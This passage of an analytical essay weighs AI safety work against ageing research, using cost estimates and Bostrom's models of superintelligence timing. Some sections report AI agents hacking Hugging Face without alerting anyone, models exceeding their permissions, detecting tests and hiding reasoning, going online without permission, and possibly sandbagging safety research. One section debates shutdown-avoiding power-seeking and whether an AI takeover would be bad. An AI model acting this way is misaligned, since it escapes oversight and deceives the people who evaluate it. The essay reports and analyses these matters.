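| The chance that nobody equally good would have done the job is 10% | 50 |
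| The field does ten times as much work | 15 |
| There is a 10% chance that the work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it | 120 |

The two alternative risks come from a forecasting tournament whose results were published in 2023. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and specialists gave 3 per cent. Both forecasts predate today's AI systems. The evidence for the 5 per cent figure is even weaker. It comes from a forum comment, and nobody has measured how much doubling safety research reduces risk.

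The student defended the 30 per cent figure with data from MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. Applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of trained people working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. But these numbers suggest that applicants are becoming easier to replace, since more of them compete for each opening. Coefficient Giving's complaint that there are more promising projects than people to run them is probably about more experienced people. Someone able to lead a new team may have a great deal of counterfactual impact, even if a graduate who narrowly wins a training place may have almost none at first.

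The last row of the table counts harm as a small deduction, but some critics think it is the main issue. One commenter on the calculator believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Before the current boom in funding, Berger relayed a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of altruists' worry about AI was to help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the claim, but thought altruists had not seriously considered it. If help and harm are equally likely and equally large, an extra researcher has no expected benefit, however high the stakes. The kind of work therefore matters more than the calculator implies. A method that makes a chatbot more obedient also makes it a better product, so it speeds up AI much more than an outside test for dangerous behaviour does.

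### The cost of saving a life

An estimate from 2022 asked the same question about money. 80,000 Hours had suggested some years earlier that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1 per cent. The estimate assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years and that the total risk was 10 per cent, which gives

$$\frac{\$100 \text{ million} \times 30}{8 \text{ billion} \times 0.01 \times 0.1} = \$375$$

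for each existing life saved. GiveWell's charities then saved a life for about $4,500, so AI safety looked twelve times as cost-effective, without counting anyone not yet born.

The figure is now mainly of historical interest because the field was much smaller then. An extra $100 million a year would add 5.4 per cent to the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, which is about a thirteenth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If a doubling cuts the risk by 5 per cent, the extra money cuts it by about 0.38 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

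| Assumption changed | Cost per existing life saved |
|---|---|
| None | $375 |
| The 1% is a full percentage point of risk | $37.50 |
| The spending is needed for 10 years | $125 |
| The spending cuts the risk by 0.38% | $990 |
| The total risk is 3% | $1,250 |
| The total risk is 0.75% | $5,000 |
| The total risk is 0.75% and the spending cuts it by 0.38% | $13,200 |

One commenter on the original estimate thought returns would fall faster than this. He guessed that after the first billion dollars, further donations would do 10 to 100 times less good, which would put the cost between $3,750 and $37,500.

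These figures allow a rough test of premise 3. With its price for bed nets corrected, Constantin's model put ageing research at between a quarter and six times the cost-effectiveness of nets. The table puts AI safety at between a third, in the last row, and well over twelve times. These ranges overlap too much to show which field is the better use of the next dollar for people alive today. The comparison is slightly biased towards AI safety, because nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Two other adjustments would matter more. Escape velocity would greatly raise the value of ageing research, and counting future generations would do the same for preventing extinction.

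### Whether alignment has become easier

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it may be turning out easier than some people feared. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) recalls that ten years ago it seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they misbehave, the reason is often easy to understand. For example, a model may cheat to finish a task. Hutchinson concludes that marginal work on alignment may be less useful than it was, partly because the problem seems easier and partly because more people now work on it.

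Some test results support this optimism. OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The company later tested whether models would exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

However, the newer model often detects when it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, thought this made its tests somewhat useless. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, which makes it harder for researchers to check why it behaved well. The fall from 48 per cent to zero is good evidence that OpenAI can train away a specific fault when there is a test for it, but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

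Real progress in alignment can raise or lower the value of extra work. If alignment is easier, the remaining risk is smaller, but each researcher may also remove a larger share of it. In the calculator, halving the risk and doubling the share removed by each doubling of work leaves the estimate at 150 lives. Extra work achieves little if alignment will almost certainly be solved without it, or if the problem is nearly hopeless. Someone who used to think alignment almost impossible should therefore value extra work more after good news.

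### AI systems that do safety research

People entering AI safety now compete with AI agents as well as other researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to tricks that get around safety rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the results were scored on public benchmarks. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements held on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

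Suppose a graduate plans to spend 3.6 years on this kind of work. If agents multiply the field's total output by ten and the graduate's own output stays the same, the expected benefit of the career falls from 150 lives to 15. The graduate might instead direct a team of agents and produce ten times as much, which would keep the expected benefit at 150 lives. Donations lose less of their value, because a donor can pay for computing time and get research from it directly.

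Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure. The hardest parts of AI safety have no such benchmark, and someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing.

Evidence from research in general suggests that AI models are still weak at choosing research approaches. Across four research areas, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers people later published. The models could identify the topics a research community was working on, but rarely its concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from a model rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on chance of success. Judging which approaches are likely to work may therefore be the most valuable thing a person can still bring to the field, but few new graduates are good at it.

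A model could also do worse safety research than it is capable of, and a funder who had replaced human researchers with it might not notice. One way to catch this is to read the model's written reasoning, but Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Until developers can rule out such hidden failures, people who can check research done by AI will become more valuable as the amount of it grows.

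### Thorstad's challenge

All these estimates multiply by the probability of catastrophe, so an argument that the probability is much lower than supporters think would weaken the case for every extra researcher. Many supporters rely on the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims:

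- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems' desire for power would lead to catastrophe, one must also show that they will care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower them to achieve their goals.

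Supporters often reply that developers will give AI systems the wrong goals by mistake. Thorstad accepts that small mistakes are likely, but argues that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, for example, is no threat to humanity. The best-known examples of serious mistakes involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

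He then discusses a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They studied an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and asked what the agent would do if the rewards were shuffled among the states. Under most shuffles, the agent gets the most reward by moving to where it can still reach more states. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so under most shuffles the agent avoids it. Turner and colleagues suggested that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

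Thorstad answers with Dreamland, an imaginary network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If designers replace the shutdown state with a big enough Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. Either the danger has an easy remedy, or the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad prefers the second conclusion. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many ways to harm her and only a few to help her. An agent's behavior depends on how it came to have its values, and the theorem does not model training.

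The objection to counting is convincing. The evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker, because a model can answer a moral question correctly and still act badly during a long task. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes how swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting anyone. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had gone online without permission. These incidents support the claim that AI systems will sometimes pursue access and resources nobody gave them, but they don't show that any system would go as far as disempowering humanity.

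Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish a large risk, not that the risk is small. He thinks such doubts make causes like poverty and global health relatively more attractive, and the same reasoning applies to research on ageing. The size of the effect depends on how convincing a reader finds his arguments. Someone who put the risk at 3 per cent, and now sees a 50 per cent chance that his arguments remove it entirely, should use 1.5 per cent. That halves the value of an extra researcher, a smaller change than several in the calculator's table.

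### High stakes and little time

The case for a high marginal value starts with the number of people at risk. Even a 0.75 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to 60 million expected deaths. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the United States) to reduce such a risk can be justified for the sake of people alive today. The exceptions were cases where the risk is low, or where it is high but spending can't reduce it. The average across his simulations was 8 per cent of GDP. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of $300 billion.

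Jones's result is a strong argument for governments to spend more on AI safety, but it is less useful to an altruist choosing between causes. Longevity research might also pass a national cost-benefit test, and a project that passes can still be a poor use of a donation, because a rich country will pay far more to protect one of its own citizens than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

Coefficient Giving says that many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner, perhaps within a few years. It thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Shorter timelines also raise the value of people who can contribute immediately and lower the value of those who still have to train. In the calculator, moving human-level AI two years earlier cuts the student's impact by almost three quarters. An experienced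 engineer who could start next month would lose much less. Someone starting a biology degree therefore has reason to doubt that moving into AI safety would let them contribute much before the most important decisions are made.

AI safety funding may soon far exceed what the field has the talent to use well. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if wealth from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation reached the field in 2028. Funding would jump to $6.84 billion that year, but organisations could use only $0.92 billion of it well, and their capacity would not catch up until 2033. These dates are doubtful, because funders already expect to give twice $0.92 billion in 2026. The money also may not arrive, because it depends on the share prices of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated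 OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. But if a surge like this does happen, an ordinary donation to AI safety will add very little for several years, and a person who can build a good organisation will be unusually valuable.

The money is also unevenly spread. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new research organisation in 2026. In the same year grantmaking.ai, a new funding scheme for small projects, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, at about $30,000 each, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Independent safety work in China has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, and talented graduates there who worry about AI usually have to do safety work as a hobby. A small grant to one of them might do far more good than the same sum added to a large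 American budget, but China's rules on charities make such grants hard to give.

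## How the ranking depends on whose lives count

The cost estimates so far do not show whether AI safety or ageing research does more for people alive today. Counting possible future people favours AI safety, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing and ageing would not. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two causes is therefore about ethics, and better cost estimates alone would not resolve it.

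### One comparison under three views

Imagine two projects. One brings the end of ageing forward by a day, and the other lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. The ageing project saves about 100,000 people, the number ageing kills in a day. The extinction project saves an expected

$$8 \text{ billion} \times 0.00001 = 80{,}000$$

existing people. The table compares the two projects under each moral view. Its inputs are assumptions for illustration, and it leaves out what either project would cost.

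| Moral view | Ending ageing a day sooner | Cutting extinction risk by 0.001 points |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | Saves 100,000 people | Saves 80,000 people |
| Impersonal | Saves 100,000 people | Saves 80,000 people and adds 1 billion future lives |
| Suffering-focused | Prevents 200,000 years of illness | Adds 10 million very bad lives |

The impersonal row assumes that if humanity survives, 10 billion people will be born every century for a million years. That makes 100 trillion people, and 0.001 per cent of them is 1 billion. The suffering-focused row assumes that everyone saved from ageing avoids two years of serious illness, and that 1 per cent of future lives are very bad.

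On a person-affecting view, the two projects do such similar amounts of good that the better choice depends on their costs. The earlier estimates for AI safety range from $37.50 to $13,200 per existing life saved, so the extinction project would cost between $3 million and $1.1 billion. The ageing project is better value if it costs less than 1.25 times as much, but nobody knows what it costs to hasten the end of ageing by a day.

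Counting years of life favours ageing research, though by how much is unclear. If everyone saved from ageing gains 1,000 years, as Ascani assumed, the ageing project adds 100 million years. If everyone saved from extinction gains an ordinary 40 years, the project to prevent extinction adds only 3.2 million. But people who escape extinction may also live to see the end of ageing. If they all did, and gained 1,000 years each, the project to prevent extinction would add 80 million years. A valence technology that made everyone's life 1 per cent better for a year would also add 80 million QALYs, though no such technology exists.

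### Possible future people

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people the future could hold. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly $10^{13}$ stars. If about 10 billion people could live around each, the supercluster could support $10^{23}$ people at once. We would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we delay settling it. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second.

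Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as a 1-percentage-point risk of never reaching it. Bostrom therefore judged a 1-point cut in existential risk to be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, the imaginary 0.001-point cut is worth a delay of 10,000 years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total welfare.

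The conclusion doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. The table shows how many future lives the 0.001-point cut adds on more modest assumptions.

| Assumed future | Possible future people | Expected lives added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion births a century, with a 10% risk of extinction in each century | 90 billion | 900,000 |
| 10 billion births a century for 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 10 million |
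| 10 billion births a century for a million years | 100 trillion | 1 billion |
| One generation throughout the supercluster | $10^{23}$ | $10^{18}$ |

Even in the first row, where humanity will probably die out within a thousand years, the extinction project does about nine times as much good as the ageing project. Anyone who accepts the impersonal view and wants to put ageing first must therefore argue that AI safety work hardly reduces the risk of extinction, or that the future is not worth much.

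Ageing research is also worth more on the impersonal view. Ascani argued that longer lives would not prevent births, because birth rates are falling due to rising wealth, not lack of room. People might even have more children if they stayed fertile for longer. But a commenter pointed out, and Ascani agreed, that the impersonal view raises the value of preventing extinction far more, so ageing research becomes a lower priority even though its own value rises. If each of the 100,000 people saved had two extra children, the ageing project would add 300,000 lives in all, a third of the figure in the table's most pessimistic row.

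### Barnett's objection

The *Astronomical Waste* argument applies well to an asteroid that would destroy all complex life. Matthew Barnett argues that it applies much less well to AI, because AI systems that wiped out humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian who cares equally about all minds that can feel has no obvious reason to prefer a civilisation run by humans. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delaying AI, which combines *Astronomical Waste* with the claim that delay makes AI safer, rests on a preference for the human species.

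Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AI systems will feel nothing, or that they will create less happiness than humans would. But he has seen few effective altruists argue for either claim, and many of them think AI systems will probably be conscious. If future generations are set aside, the choice is mostly about people alive now, who have to weigh the chance that AI kills them against the chance that they die waiting for medicine it could have produced. He thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent do better by speeding AI up.

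Critics replied that equating the value of an AI civilisation with that of a human one is a strong claim, and that Barnett gave no evidence for it. One thought AI systems would probably not care about what people care about, so the future would be worse by human standards. Barnett answered that judging by "human standards" assumes what he was questioning, and that with so little evidence an AI civilisation might as easily be better as worse.

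Barnett is right that few people have made the utilitarian case in detail. But his argument works only if an AI civilisation would have almost exactly the same expected value as a human one, or more. If it were worth 90 per cent as much, preventing the takeover would save the other 10 per cent. In the example with 100 trillion future people, that is still worth 100 million lives, a thousand times the benefit of the ageing project. His argument also does not weaken the case for preventing pandemics, since a virus would not build a civilisation afterwards.

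### Suffering-focused replies

A suffering-focused altruist can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still not want a larger future population, because more people could mean more suffering. One altruist with this view estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of large catastrophes from pandemics or nuclear war would only delay the settlement of space, because survivors would eventually rebuild. Preventing every such catastrophe would therefore make settlement, and any suffering it brings, 10 to 20 per cent more likely. The writer concluded that this work was unpromising for people focused on suffering, and possibly harmful by their standards. The writer added that suffering-focused people still should not try to make extinction more likely, because most other people care deeply about survival and cooperating with them does more good.

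AI is different because a system with the wrong goals would probably spread through space itself after getting rid of humans. It might create huge numbers of minds for uses such as labor or simulations, without caring whether they suffered. It might also get into conflicts with other AI systems, which could threaten to cause suffering to get what they want. A system that cared about suffering would avoid most of this, so suffering-focused altruists have reason to support some work on alignment.

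They also have a reason to be careful about which work they support, because a system with almost the right goals could be worse than one with random goals. For example, a system built to create as many happy minds as possible, but with a faulty idea of happiness, might fill galaxies with miserable ones. The same altruist judged alignment research roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers ignored such near misses, and very good if they guarded against them. The most promising work included methods that let people correct an AI system after building it, policies to prevent a reckless race, and research on how AI systems could bargain without threats.

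For altruists who share Vinding's focus on the worst futures, the main opportunity cost of ordinary alignment research may therefore be other work on AI, rather than longevity research or better painkillers.

The size of this group depends on how much more weight people give to suffering than to happiness. The writer put the dividing line very roughly at 100 times as much. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters ten times as much as creating equally extreme happiness would still want a large future, provided it is likely to contain far more happiness than suffering. In that case, many people who say they prioritise suffering would rank the causes much as an impersonal utilitarian does.

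### Why a person-affecting view leaves the question open

Ageing will kill most people now alive, but extinction would kill all of them, so someone who cares only about existing people need not favour longevity research over preventing extinction. In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only existing people matter. He first assumed that nobody then alive would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, in which case each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He regarded that as a disaster on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so the best cause for an altruist would depend on where they could contribute most.

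Some people alive today may live for thousands of years or more, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. This possibility gives them much more to lose from extinction, but they also have to avoid dying of old age before such long lives become possible. A utilitarian with a person-affecting view should therefore balance safety against speed, while one who wants the largest total should always choose safety.

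Research that brings benefits only in the next century is worth little on a person-affecting view, however many lives it saves. If ageing ends in 2150, most of the people who benefit are not yet alive. Some person-affecting views also count future people who will exist whatever we do, but Bostrom pointed out that any large change to the world affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born afterwards are mostly different people. In practice, even these views cover few people beyond those already alive.

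Even for people alive now, laboratory research may not be the fastest way to end ageing. If advanced AI would end it sooner, a person-affecting altruist might want to speed up AI or make it safe enough to use early.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), published more than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom worked out what the trade-off between speed and safety implies for existing people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and Bostrom assumes it could cure ageing. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, so if superintelligence were never built, people it could have saved would die.

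The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person about 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone faces the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure $x$, launching raises life expectancy when

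$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.97$$

On these assumptions, people alive today would live longer on average even if superintelligence had a 97 per cent chance of killing them all.

The general version includes how good life is as well as how long it lasts:

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would drop from 97 to 33 per cent. If it made life twice as good but no longer, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Someone who expects AI to greatly improve valence but not slow ageing could therefore still find a large risk worth taking.

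### Waiting for safer AI

The choice is rarely between now and never, because waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Bostrom next assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the risk falls. If the logarithm is zero or negative, launching at once gives the longest expected life.

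Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now and falls by 10 per cent of its value each year. The best delay is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19 per cent. Waiting another year would lower it by just under two percentage points, which is too little to outweigh the deaths during that year. If the risk halved every year, the best delay would be only 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If it fell by only 1 per cent of its value a year, it would be best to launch at once. The best delay is therefore longest when the risk falls slowly, but still fast enough to justify waiting.

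Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. The table applies his formulas to the same example, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
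| People are averse to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of a life lasting many centuries. A better life after launch shortens the delay because people lose more with each year of waiting. Risk aversion lengthens it because people do not value lifespan in proportion to its length. The degree of risk aversion in the table comes from health economics studies that asked people about their own health, so it may be too low for a gamble with everyone's life.

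Bostrom also considers a world in which researchers learn most once they can study the finished system. In that case, he often finds it best to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

All these delays depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe while delaying development by no more than a year. In his model, no policy can do both if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the main scenario assumes.

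### The two causes in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's formulas can also be used to compare AI safety with longevity research for people alive today. Suppose superintelligence will launch in ten years whatever anyone does. AI safety work could make the risk fall by 11 per cent of its value each year instead of 10. Longevity research could cut the yearly risk of death before the launch by a tenth. The table shows how much each change would add to the average person's life expectancy.

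| Risk of catastrophe today | Faster safety progress | Lower mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 23 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 27 years |

Most of the gain from lower mortality comes from the extra people who survive until the launch and can then expect to live for centuries. The gain from safety work depends much more on how dangerous AI is.

Cutting the world's death rate by a tenth is harder than speeding up safety research by a tenth. It means preventing about 6 million deaths a year, starting now, and no treatment for ageing is close to doing that, whereas speeding up safety research means improving a field of roughly 1,100 full-time staff. For someone who thinks the risk is 50 per cent, AI safety is therefore probably the better choice even if only existing people matter. At 5 per cent the answer is much less clear, and ordinary global health work may beat both safety and ageing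 research, because it can lower death rates within ten years.

### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the share of people whom superintelligence kills. Under the simplest model, it would then also be better to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that horrifying, though it is arguably better than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

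Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The simplest model ignores risk aversion and how fairly gains and losses are distributed. He added that selecting people to kill may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. His reply deals with the 97 per cent figure, but the later models still favour launching despite large risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, the formula favours launching when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 per cent.

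The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objected to the moral view itself, arguing that most people care about more than their own years and comfort. In *Full speed ahead!*, he predicts that the average person would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also accuses Bostrom of making a case for haste that Bostrom can disown whenever someone objects, since the paper leaves future generations for later work.

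Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion by saying that the person-affecting view is only one part of a more complicated ethics he holds, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. He thinks people's concern for their ageing parents roughly cancels out their concern for their children, which favours waiting. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends.

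That reply is convincing, and even a little concern for the future changes the results greatly. One commenter proposed testing the model with people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they could wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. The large risks that the paper finds acceptable are therefore acceptable only to people who give future generations almost no weight.

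Bostrom's models also leave out fates worse than death, which matter most to people with suffering-focused views. Several commenters feared that whoever controlled superintelligence might enslave or torment everyone else. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good, the threshold in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk, someone with 10 years left gains most from a delay of about 4 months, and someone with 60 years left from a delay of nearly 13 years. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the wait. But poor people may not be willing to gamble, which is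 another reason to take Haggstrom's point about consent seriously.

Bostrom does not recommend the paper's optimal delays as policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving development into secret military programmes or becoming permanent. These dangers are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they weaken the case for some pauses more than others.

### How longer lives change the best delay

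Another objection, from a commenter, is that Bostrom gives elaborate estimates for safety progress but none for the chance that medicine defeats ageing without superintelligence. If that chance is large, existing people lose much less by waiting for superintelligence than the main results imply.

The paper includes a scenario in which death rates fall. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with roughly the risk of death that people now face in less than ten. Waiting would become less dangerous once they knew the treatments were coming, even before the treatments were available.

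Bostrom also considers an extreme case in which mortality falls to the level he expects after a successful launch as soon as superintelligence is ready, even before it is launched. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically. Most of the safety gains in this model come soon after the system is ready, so waiting longer adds little safety. Discounting also gives people a reason to want the better life early, even when waiting doesn't raise their risk of dying. With a 1.5 per cent discount rate, the best pauses become much longer when the risk remains high.

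The effect is larger if safety progress is steady. The earlier example assumed a 50 per cent starting risk, 10 per cent progress a year and a life twice as good after launch. If mortality in that example fell immediately to the same very low level, the best delay would rise from 6.7 to 14.1 years at a 3 per cent discount rate, and from 7.7 to 19.4 years at 1.5 per cent. Ordinary medical progress would lengthen the delay far less. Without discounting or any gain in quality of life, a 10 per cent fall in mortality would add about ten months to the original delay of 9.4 years.

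In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the delay that is best for existing people. But he thought technical progress had been slow, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to affect global death rates. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

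### Longevity research as a way to reduce AI risk

Longevity research might make AI safer if longer lives make waiting more attractive. Someone entering longevity research proposed this to other effective altruists. People who build AI may see it as their best chance of a much longer life, and risk losing a few decades of life for a chance to gain centuries. If ordinary medicine began to extend life quickly, they would have more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from rushing, and might switch from making AI more powerful to making it safer.

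Bostrom's simplest model suggests that medical progress would have to be very large to substantially reduce the risk worth taking to launch superintelligence. If people could expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, the highest risk worth taking would be 97 per cent. It would fall to 94 per cent with 80 more years, 86 per cent with 200 and 50 per cent with 700. Longer lives might affect when people want to launch superintelligence more than whether they want it at all.

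The proposal's author raised three criticisms of it. One is that its argument also applies to cancer research and other conventional medicine, which lengthen lives too, though hardly anyone considers them a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. The author saw no strong reason to expect research labelled "longevity" to lengthen lives faster than the rest of medicine. This is a serious problem for donors, because it leaves the proposal without a particular field to support.

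The author also admitted that it was premature to assume AI researchers want longer lives. They might care more about wealth, power, professional success or the thrill of discovery, and someone should ask them before building a strategy on their motives. Haggstrom suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. If that is true of other leaders, better medicine would do little to slow them down. Even a leader who wanted to slow down might keep going because competitors did.

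The remaining criticism is that longer lives could make AI more dangerous. AI safety is a young field, and researchers who make AI more capable may be older on average than safety researchers, so longer careers could help capabilities research more. Early success against ageing might also encourage people who see no danger in AI to keep developing it in order to end ageing completely.

The author still thought longevity research was probably good for AI safety on balance, but proposed it for people whose talents lay in fields such as medicine or economics, and advised those suited to technical safety research or policy to stay there. The author also expected the proposal to be of little use if human-level AI arrived within about ten years, as many experts now expect. If they are right, longevity research could probably do no more in time than produce a trial result convincing enough to make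 people expect much longer lives.

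## Whether advanced AI would do the other work anyway

Premise 4 faces an objection that, if sound, would count against both ageing research and valence technologies. The objection is that advanced AI will cure ageing and relieve suffering far better than today's researchers could if it goes well, and that nobody will be left to benefit from their work if it goes badly. Effective altruists have debated this, for example in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (2025), where one reply was that nobody knows when such AI will arrive.

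The heads of two AI companies have encouraged the hope that advanced AI would do the other work. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on American television that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in roughly five to ten years.

### Undercutting and outweighing

People who make this objection often confuse two claims. The first is that AI undercuts other work by making it useless, or nearly so. The second is that AI safety outweighs other work because it does more good, even if the other work stays as useful as ever. Premise 4 contradicts the first claim, and premise 3 contradicts the second.

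Suppose a year of ageing research would do 100 units of good if nobody ever built advanced AI. If a year of AI safety work does 500 units, it does more good than ageing research whether or not AI will cure ageing. If it does only 60, ageing research does more good unless AI would make more than 40 of its 100 units redundant. The chance that AI would do the other work anyway therefore changes the choice only where that work would otherwise have come out ahead, which seldom happens on an impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, the cost estimates for AI safety and ageing research overlap, so discounting ageing research by a half or two-thirds could decide which is better.

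### Three ways AI might undercut other causes

In 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for effective altruists, examined the undercutting claim. Its staff had heard people working outside AI question their own projects at a conference, and had heard potential funders doubt the value of anything unrelated to AI. The organisation distinguished three versions of the claim.

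In the hopeful version of the argument, an aligned superintelligence will solve these problems itself. The team replied that whatever people achieve before then still counts, so five years of saved lives are a real gain even if AI takes over in the sixth. They also replied that the same argument would make AI safety work pointless, since a superintelligence able to solve everything else could presumably solve safety too. This second reply is weaker, because people have to make an AI safe, but don't have to cure ageing, before they can trust it with the job.

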